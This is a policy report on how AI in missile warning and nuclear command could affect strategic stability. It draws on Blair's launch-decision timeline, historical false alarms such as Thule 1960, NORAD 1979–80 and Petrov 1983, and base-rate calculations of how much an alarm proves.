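# Rapid response and strategic stability when AI enters nuclear and conventional forces

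## What are strategic stability and rapid response, and why do they conflict?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up its forces for fear of falling behind. Rapid response is the ability to detect an attack, decide how to respond and carry out that decision before the attack destroys the means of doing so. Nuclear-armed states want both, but since the 1950s they have found that steps towards one can weaken the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up warning, analysis and orders, and the dispute is over how that speed would affect stability.

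### Deterrence and the fear of being struck first

Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on the threat of retaliation. One state refrains from attacking another because it expects retaliation so destructive that no gain could be worth it. That expectation makes sense only if the victim has second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. A first strike is a nuclear attack intended to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them. Winnefeld (2019) argues in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that stable deterrence depends on no state being able to carry out a successful first strike.

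Strategic stability weakens when a state doubts its second-strike capability. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose each of two rivals could destroy much of the other's arsenal by striking first. Neither wants a war, but each knows that the other might strike first out of fear, and that the other suspects the same of it. A leader can therefore come to think that striking is less dangerous than waiting. Acton (2013) stresses in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that this was a fairly modest claim. Schelling argued only that such fear could push an already severe crisis into war, and never that it was the main cause of wars.

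Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns this pressure to strike first during a crisis, while arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build or deploy new forces in peacetime. Acton treats them as one phenomenon on different timescales, and his cases support this reasonably well. A state that fears for its forces can fire them if it has only minutes or hours. Given hours or days, it can raise their alert level, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack, and as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast. Over months, it can move weapons it already has, as the Soviet Union did when it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev seems to have decided to send them partly because he learned that the United States had studied a first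 strike the summer before. Over years, a state can build new weapons.

### A term with several meanings

Governments use "strategic stability" loosely. Acton sets out three senses noticed by Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms-control talks. In the narrowest sense, it means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest sense, it means peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world.

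In a joint statement of June 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed on a narrow version of strategic stability, which they described as "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike" (quoted in Arbatov, 2022). Troitskiy (2021) points out that this did not commit either side to avoiding every conflict. The term has since taken on broader meanings. In *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell (2025) examined what Russian official documents treat as threats to stability. Missile defences and precision conventional weapons fit the narrow sense, since both could weaken Russian retaliation. The documents also include threats outside that sense, such as the destabilisation of individual states (McDowell takes this as a reference to the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan) and the flow of information across borders for political ends.

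China and Russia used "strategic stability" broadly in their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), where they complained of American missile defence and weapons in space, and of alliances expanding near their borders. American usage is narrower but still imprecise. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them, by Acton's count.

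The narrow sense of strategic stability is the useful one for judging a faster military system because it raises an answerable question: does the system give anyone a new reason to strike first or build more weapons? Critics have long objected that wars start for political reasons and that the technical state of the forces matters much less. Acton agrees, but argues that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is still highly desirable that nobody feels pressed to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other side is about to.

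He would narrow the term further, to exclude cases where a state uses a nuclear weapon because it is losing a conventional war, because the remedies differ. Hardier forces and better warning address the fear of a first strike, while a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats calls for something like a better conventional balance. The remedies do differ, but a fast conventional war could also push a losing state towards nuclear use, and a definition that left this out would hide one of the ways speed matters.

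### Warning, command and the choice of when to launch

Before a leader can retaliate, somebody has to detect the attack, tell the leader and send the order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, people, procedures and communication links that a state uses to inform, make and carry out a nuclear decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns against thinking of NC3 as one machine with one button. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many ordinary sensors and networks also feed into them, so software that is formally outside NC3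 can still affect what a president is told.

A state that detects incoming missiles can launch on warning, which means retaliating before the warheads explode, or it can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever remains. Launching on warning avoids losing missiles in fixed silos, which the attacker can target in advance. It also guards against losing the people and communication links that would carry the order, which Winnefeld gives as a reason why the United States built the ability to respond while under attack. But the leader has to act on sensor reports alone, with no explosion to confirm them, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A leader who waits can be sure the attack is real, but may be killed or have far fewer weapons left to retaliate with.

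Policy has shifted between these two positions. In 1981 President Reagan directed US forces not to rely on an irrevocable launch on warning, but to be ready to launch bombers, which can be recalled. In 1997 a US official said the country was technically able to launch on warning but did not rely on doing so. The Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 reports on Chinese military power described China as moving towards a launch-on-warning posture. Winnefeld argues instead for an option to delay the response.

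The choice matters so much because decision time is short. Decision time is the time between a credible warning and the last moment at which a leader's order would still take effect, and under launch on warning it can be only minutes. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, observed in a paper that false alarms have occurred, though none has ever set off a nuclear war, and that both the United States and Russia keep forces that they can launch before an attack lands.

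### The always/never problem

The underlying difficulty is usually called the always/never dilemma, a name given by the political scientist Peter Feaver. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off otherwise. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than armies control ordinary ones. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make another harder to meet.

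Their main example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the 1950s for cases when there was no time to get his decision. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. As long as those commanders can still act, an enemy can't prevent a nuclear response by killing the president or cutting communications from Washington.

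For this to work, the commander must be able to launch without a code from Washington, which may have been destroyed, and everyone further down the chain must accept the commander's order as genuine. As Feaver and Geers note, a commander with this authority could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised. Preparing for the loss of the government weakens the protection against a rogue or panicked general. General Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, gave grounds for this worry in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Coded locks make unauthorised use harder, but they can leave a weapon useless if the code never arrives.

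Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states make nuclear use in a crisis more likely when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early, even if neither side has formally crossed the other's red line. He attributes this to the steps these states must take to keep their forces constantly ready.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

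*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The US Air Force commissioned the work after escalation ran out of control in a 2004 war game, surprising both players and controllers.

Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a state that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into backing down. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent nobody intended or foresaw. For example, the Soviet Union may have put some of its nuclear forces on alert in response to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983. Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, such as a missile crew launching without orders.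 Escalation is also accidental when a leader retaliates because a faulty warning system shows missiles that don't exist, even though the leader gave the order deliberately.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) cautions that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a reason to doubt that any collision at sea could start a world war. It is less reassuring about false warnings, because policymakers would authorise the strike themselves based on wrong information.

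### What "AI" refers to, and where the human stands

Much confusion about AI in nuclear forces comes from using one word for four different kinds of system.

Rule-based automation, which is decades old, follows instructions engineers wrote in advance and always produces the same output from the same input. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile-warning systems use it to identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then pass this information to human operators to validate.

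Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on examples until it can identify new cases, such as a mobile missile launcher in a satellite image or a submarine's sound in a noisy ocean. The classifier can find patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but this makes it harder to explain why it gave a particular answer.

An analyst can have a language model draft an intelligence assessment or a list of military options. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also worried that a model could help write a routine assessment far from any nuclear headquarters, and that this assessment could then feed into another one. By the time the material reaches nuclear planners, nobody may remember that a machine wrote part of it.

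AI agents perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal with little or no supervision. The other kinds of AI mostly serve in decision-support systems, software that filters information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides.

These differences explain an apparent contradiction. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner described automation and AI as integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software as AI, while Shanahan presumably has newer systems in mind. Even so, his claim fits poorly with testimony that both works quote, in which the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the command will use AI and machine learning to speed up decision-making.

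The degree of human control over a system is separate from the kind of software it uses. A simple rule-based device could fire with no human involved, while an advanced language model may only write memos. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system can act without authorisation, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

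The United States and others have pledged to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. This settles who has the authority but doesn't ensure that person has good information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking even when other evidence contradicts it, is likely to be worst when time is short. Shanahan is equally wary of the opposite error, in which a commander rejects a correct machine warning on gut instinct.

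### The case for speed and the case against

A state that cannot respond to an attack in time may invite one. If a first strike would destroy its missiles in their silos and kill its leaders before they could give an order, a rival in a crisis has something to gain by going first, and the state, knowing this, has reason to fire early. On this view, faster warning and more reliable communications are stabilising because they convince the rival that a first strike would fail. They also allow a leader who trusts them to hold back.

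A state that responds too readily may start a war by mistake. Forces ready to launch within minutes leave little time to discover that a warning was false. Preparing to respond also carries risks. Acton notes that sending mobile missiles out of their bases makes them harder to destroy, but can also alarm the opponent and raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Shanahan accepts that AI could help stability through better early warning, but thinks the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or reducing the human role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. This is an experienced officer's judgement, and he says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

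The degree to which strategic stability and rapid response conflict depends a good deal on a state's forces. In the 1950s the US Navy argued that a small number of missiles on hard-to-find submarines would give a president time to think, because he would not have to retaliate immediately or lose the chance. A state with such submarines can wait out an attack, provided that somebody survives to give the order and the order gets through. But if a state has only a few missiles in known places, slowing down increases its risk of losing them all.

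## How many minutes does a nuclear decision have, and which could AI save?

A ballistic missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. For a launch on warning, every step from detection to launch has to fit into those 30 minutes. By most public estimates, the president has between two and ten minutes to decide. AI could shorten some of the other steps, but the president gets more time to think only if nobody uses the saved minutes to launch sooner.

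### The thirty minutes, step by step

The most detailed public timeline is Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). Blair knew the procedure firsthand, having been a launch officer for the Minuteman, the American land-based missile. He also had a case to make, because he opposed launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, considers him the policy's most persistent and best-informed critic. The first two columns below follow his timeline, and the third is a judgement about what limits the speed of each step.

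| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to warning centres | Physics |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Physics and human judgement |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers by phone or video | Reaching people |
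| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Human speech and understanding |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack | Physics |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult advisers | Human judgement |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity with a code | Security procedure |
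| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and sends the launch order | Procedure and communications |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles | Security procedure |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence | Physics and launch plan |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Physics |

The president may have to decide without key advisers. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that during exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach them in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. In some high-threat situations, the briefing could shrink to 30 seconds, and the president would then have six minutes or less to decide.

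The explainer *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* puts the briefing at less than a minute and the decision at less than ten. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is real. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates 18 to 28 minutes, but this has to cover warning and command as well as the decision. It subtracts only the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines.

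Lewis's and Blair's estimates may be closer than they look. Radar reports are still arriving during Blair's seven minutes of deliberation, so the president spends much of that time listening to officers' updates. The public estimates are also less independent than their number suggests. For example, the Congressional Research Service (2024) quoted Blair when it explained to Congress how fast an order would travel.

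### Why the deadline exists

The deadline comes almost entirely from the silo missiles. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the launch. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, that submarines can hide and bombers can fly to another base, but the United States has no way to move its silo missiles to safety.

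Even then, the pressure depends on the size of the attack. If Russia fired at a few silos, hundreds of other land-based missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers, and the president would have little reason to hurry. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high in only two cases. One is a massive counterforce strike (an attack on weapons and command systems) that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. The other is an attack that the president fears will kill him or cut his communications before he can give an order.

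*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* treats the short timeline as a Cold War leftover, since most American warheads are now on submarines and deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from silos. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of a quick launch. They argue that Russia would be less tempted to attack the silos if it could not be sure of finding missiles in them. Both sides assume that the submarines would survive, but they disagree about how much deterrence the silos add and whether it is worth the risk of a hurried mistake.

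### Shorter flights

Blair estimates that a missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes. In his longer timeline, ten minutes pass before the president starts deliberating, and another five pass between the decision and the first launch from a silo. Together these take up all 15 minutes, so the president has no time to deliberate unless officers skip or compress some steps.

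The silos are far inland, so the more likely target of such an attack is the government in Washington. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight. Faster processing cannot give a president more time if no sensor has detected the missile.

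India and Pakistan are so close that a missile could fly between their capitals in roughly six minutes. On the ballistic path that needs the least energy, a missile covers R metres in about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, which gives a flight time of roughly 380 seconds. This estimate ignores air resistance, the curvature of the Earth and the time the engine burns.

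American warning teams would spend four minutes on their first report, and the president might not join the call until the ninth minute. Neither India nor Pakistan would have time for such a procedure if the other launched a missile. Their leaders would have to ride out the attack or settle the response beforehand, for example by pre-delegating launch authority. Even if software saved two minutes, they would still have no time for a conference.

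Hypersonic glide vehicles change the timeline less than their name suggests. A rocket carries the vehicle up and releases it to glide towards its target, turning on the way. The warheads of intercontinental missiles already travel at hypersonic speed, so a glider covering the same distance would not arrive much sooner. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, lists hypersonic weapons with regional and submarine-launched missiles as systems that could leave only minutes of warning. This is true of a glider launched from nearby, mainly because the distance is short.

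Gliders matter more for confirming an attack. American satellites would still detect the rocket's exhaust, but a glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later. Its target is also harder to predict because it can turn, and it may come from an unexpected direction. Hays points out that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that China tested a system in July and August 2021 that could exploit the gap.

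To guard against false alarms, the United States relies on two independent kinds of warning sensor, normally satellites and radars. If the attack came from a glider, the president might have only satellite data for most of the available time.

### What AI could do at each step

Advocates of AI in nuclear command seldom say how many minutes it would save. Blair's timeline at least gives an upper limit for each step, because software can't save more time than the step takes.

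The first assessment takes about three minutes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combining the result with other intelligence, and looking for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A classifier might recognise a type of missile within seconds. But by Blair's figures the rocket burns for four to seven minutes, and nobody can know exactly where it will land while its engine is still changing its speed. Agahi also doubts that an AI system would understand enough of the political and military context to tell whether a launch is an attack. AI could probably save one or two minutes here at most.

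Notifying the president and gathering the advisers takes up to five minutes, most of it spent reaching people. Better software could place the calls and keep the lines open, but a sleeping defence secretary would take just as long to wake. Blair also warns that secure communications are much less reliable when the president is travelling.

Using AI to draft options would save almost no time in a full-scale attack, because Strategic Command prepares the options in advance, the president's military aide carries a one-page summary of the main ones, and the briefing already takes a minute or less. In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, spoke of saving time in a different situation, in which a president asks how to carry out a particular plan. He said he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, as reported in TWZ's *How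 The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

That would save much more time than anything available in the 30-minute timeline, but it applies to slower crises, such as the hours after an enemy has used a few nuclear weapons against an ally. Chambers and colleagues treat windows of hours or days separately from those that last minutes. They see a different danger in the longer windows, which is that leaders may misread what the enemy wanted or order a limited strike that provokes a larger one. Faster drafting could give a president time to examine that danger, but it could also produce more options than anyone has time to read.

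Radars can't confirm a missile attack until the missiles come into view. AI could then help separate warheads from decoys and debris, but it can't bring the missiles into view any sooner.

Sending the order takes about two minutes. At a 2025 Air Force symposium, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI to find the fastest and most secure path from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of a hundred possible routes an enemy had compromised. This might save seconds on an ordinary day, but it would help more after an attack had destroyed some of the links, when the order might otherwise never arrive. It could therefore reduce the pressure to launch early, even if it saved no time before the first explosion.

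The steps after that are slow partly on purpose. Crews check codes, and two people must agree before either can act. Hays notes that engineers built delay into permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, so that people have a last chance to intervene. Software could remove some of this delay, but that would also remove the protection against an unauthorised launch. The silo missiles then need about five minutes to launch in sequence, which faster data processing can't shorten.

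### Two uses for three saved minutes

An optimistic but plausible estimate is that AI could save three minutes by speeding up the assessment and the conference, so that the briefing ends at minute 7 instead of minute 10. The government could then keep the original deadline and give the president ten minutes instead of seven, or keep the president's seven minutes and launch three minutes sooner.

| | Blair's timeline | Saved time goes to deliberation | Saved time goes to an earlier launch |
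|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing ends | Minute 10 | Minute 7 | Minute 7 |
| President must decide by | Minute 17 | Minute 17 | Minute 14 |
| Time to deliberate | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Radars report | Minutes 10–15 | Minutes 10–15 | Minutes 10–15 |
| Silo missiles leave | Minutes 22–27 | Minutes 22–27 | Minutes 19–24 |

There are sensible reasons for launching earlier. In Blair's timeline, the last American missile leaves its silo at about the moment the first Russian warheads arrive, so any delay could mean losing missiles. Three minutes would give commanders a margin. Chambers and colleagues also count acting too late as a form of miscalculation, as when a president is unsure of the warning, holds back, and then suffers further strikes that a quicker response might have prevented.

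The decision now falls at minute 14, when the radars may not have finished reporting, so the president could be ordering a nuclear strike on evidence from only one kind of sensor. With the same software but a deadline of minute 17, the radar reports should all be in, and the president has three more minutes to ask what they mean.

It also matters which minutes the software saves. If the three minutes came out of the five between the decision and the first launch, the president could wait until minute 20, five minutes after the radars should have reported. That would give the same ten minutes of deliberation as before, but more of them would come when the evidence is in. But much of the work in those five minutes is checking that the order is genuine. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, which is a reason to be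 careful about trimming the checks.

According to Blair, the military has tried to relieve the pressure on the president by starting the procedure earlier, when it is less certain that a launch is a threat. This gives the president more time, but it also means more calls about missiles that turn out to be harmless. During the Cold War, not even the serious false alarms reached the president. In the decade or so before Blair wrote, officers notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times, partly because there were more missile launches around the world to track.

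Whether leaders would use saved time to deliberate depends on procedures and habits, and the sources disagree on this point. Blair believed the system pushes presidents to launch, citing General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who called it "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to look for more decision time, but Blair found that exercises still put the president under the same pressure.

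Chambers and colleagues reject this account. They say that a launch is one possible outcome and never the default, and that leaders would move back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing responses. They note that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. They also stress that staff recognized every past false missile warning as false before it came to a presidential decision.

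Both accounts may be partly right, because policy and practice can differ. Chambers and colleagues describe what the United States intends and what its forces make possible, while Blair and Butler describe what officers rehearse. In a real attack, with a few minutes left, what officers have rehearsed would probably matter more. If the checklists require officers to ask for a decision as soon as the briefing ends, faster software will just lead them to ask sooner.

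The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that some specialists at a February 2025 workshop thought AI could usefully widen the decision window, while others feared it would narrow it because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. This was a discussion among 30 people, not an experiment, but it suggests how the minutes AI saves could be lost without anyone choosing to give them up.

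### What the United States has fielded and what it plans

Automation has been part of American missile warning from the start. Hays recounts that the first warning radars, designed in the 1950s, used automatic signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered returns. By the 1970s, warning satellites were automatically distinguishing missile exhaust from other heat sources. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States now uses rule-based software to combine early-warning data from several command centres.

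Machine learning in this field is mostly at an earlier stage. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a filter for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Agahi presents the filter as promising if it works, but does not report that it is in service. Such a filter could save operators from chasing false tracks, provided it doesn't discard a real one. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

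Global Strike Command's statements are about the future. Neuman told the 2025 symposium that "the speed is probably the most critical thing" and that AI had to be part of the next generation of nuclear command, but he didn't claim that AI was already choosing the routes for launch orders. He also conceded that users couldn't tell from the output if someone had corrupted the data, and concluded that a human must stay in the loop. But that person could catch corrupted data only with a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

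The newest project is also a plan. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, invited companies to submit proposals by 24 September for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence into one continuously updated view of space and missile threats. The unit wants new data to appear on screen within five seconds, ideally two. Each alert must come with a confidence score, and the software must show its reasoning and the sources of its data.

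This request does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) put it in the context of missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A few seconds can matter a great deal to them but matter much less to a president, since the warning teams in Blair's timeline have about three minutes for their first assessment and spend much of it waiting for the missile's path to become clear. The more significant detail for nuclear stability may be that the unit wants alerts that can feed automated workflows as well as human analysts, because ordinary military software can end up feeding nuclear command.

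Old equipment has slowed the adoption of AI in nuclear command. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that much of the American system is not modern enough to run AI operationally. They also knew of no agreed guidance or measures for judging proposals to add it. Certification is another obstacle. Hays explains that the main nuclear warning and communications satellites must pass a rigorous formal process showing that they will work exactly as intended, even under attack. Nobody has settled how to apply that standard to large networks that mix commercial and military satellites, or how to guarantee nuclear safety when machine learning combines their data.

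The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said its main effort was going into planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and that it had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. They knew of some continuing nuclear work, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Other nuclear work may be secret, but their judgement fits the public record better than the officers' enthusiasm does.

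## Can AI make missile warning both faster and more reliable?

A faster warning helps a president only if it is at least as trustworthy as the slower one it replaces. AI could probably improve both speed and reliability where engineers already understand what goes wrong. Showing that AI would handle unforeseen errors is much harder, and such errors caused some of the worst false alarms on record.

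### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the radar had picked up its own signal bouncing off the rising Moon, which nobody had considered when designing the system. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks. Accounts of the response range from a calm equipment check to near panic, so there is no reliable figure for how long it took. In one popular version, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon called off the alert because he reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was in New York at the time. If the story is true, his decision depended on political knowledge that no sensor could supply.

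The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack. A simulated attack meant for testing reached the live displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and went from there to other command posts. The displays showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that officers noticed something wrong within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The officers took less than six minutes to decide the alarm was false, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

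NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The archive also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from phoning Carter to report an all-out attack. Gates set this at three in the morning, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* places the alarm shortly before nine, so at least some of the story's details are probably wrong.

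In June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD began inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that on 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, and the number soon jumped. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the posts were seeing different numbers, and the pattern made no sense as an attack.

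Ending the alert took much longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives 32 minutes from the first false display to the end of the emergency conference, and the times in NORAD's chronology, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, add up to the same figure. A real missile from Russia would have landed by then. Engineers then installed software to catch the error if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June, the software failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

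In the best-known alarm, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more, shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up that night in a way that made high clouds reflect as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor.

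The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged within minutes that the alarm was false. He later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. In 2013 he admitted that he had never been sure.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that he was the last safeguard, because at least three layers of assessment stood above his command centre. Podvig also thinks the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. Bruce Blair, however, believed that Soviet leaders, with a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated.

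On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a research rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It was launched to study the northern lights, and Russia had received notice of the launch, but it looked like an American submarine-launched missile on its way to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association, President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no wider attack, a reasonable inference because Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock.

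Forden estimates that each alarm from 1979 onwards lasted less than ten minutes. That fits the 1979 alarm and may fit those of 1983 and 1995, but it is too short for the June 1980 alarm unless that alarm is counted as ending when officers first stopped believing the displays.

In both the 1979 and 1980 American false alarms, officers found the error by checking a source that the fault had not affected. Petrov could draw on ground radars, which had detected no missiles, and on his own idea of how a war would start. A faster system would have to keep these checks or replace them with equally good ones.

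### How much an alarm proves

A warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). With the same sensors, designers usually can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a continuing problem for the American satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch and so also picked up other sources of heat.

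In 1979, American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about such events and about changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders, across 1979 and 1980. By the time Hart and Goldwater reported, nobody had called a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president.

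How much an alarm proves depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often real attacks happen in the first place. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = (D × p) / (D × p + F)

Here p is the chance of a real attack in a given period, D is the chance that the system detects it, and F is the expected number of false alarms in the same period.

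Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but produces one serious false alarm a year. It would then average 0.00099 true alarms a year, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one a century, the share of real alarms would still be only 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01), or about 9%.

The chance of attack is an assumption, since nobody can measure it. One serious false alarm a year is the right order of magnitude for the period that Hart and Goldwater studied, which had four threat assessment conferences in under two years. With a lower threshold for what counts as an alarm, a smaller share of alarms would be real. If all 78 possible threats in 1979 counted, the share would be about one in 79,000.

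This also explains how the Thule radar could report 99.9% certainty and be wrong. It had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear. But a close match with the expected signal is only one part of calculating how likely an attack is, and a modern classifier's confidence score could mislead an officer in the same way.

### The same alarm in a crisis

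According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), officers were sceptical of the November 1979 false alarm from the start because relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm. Within months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The same warning would then have been easier to believe, and to some extent rightly, because a real attack was more likely.

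The table below applies the same formula to a two-week crisis. It keeps the detection rate at 99% and assumes that false alarms occur at their usual rate, so the expected number in two weeks is about 0.04 under the present system and 0.0004 under the improved one.

| Chance of a real attack | Share of alarms that are real, with one false alarm a year | Share of alarms that are real, with one false alarm a century |
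|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 over an ordinary year | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 over a two-week crisis | about 20% | 96% |
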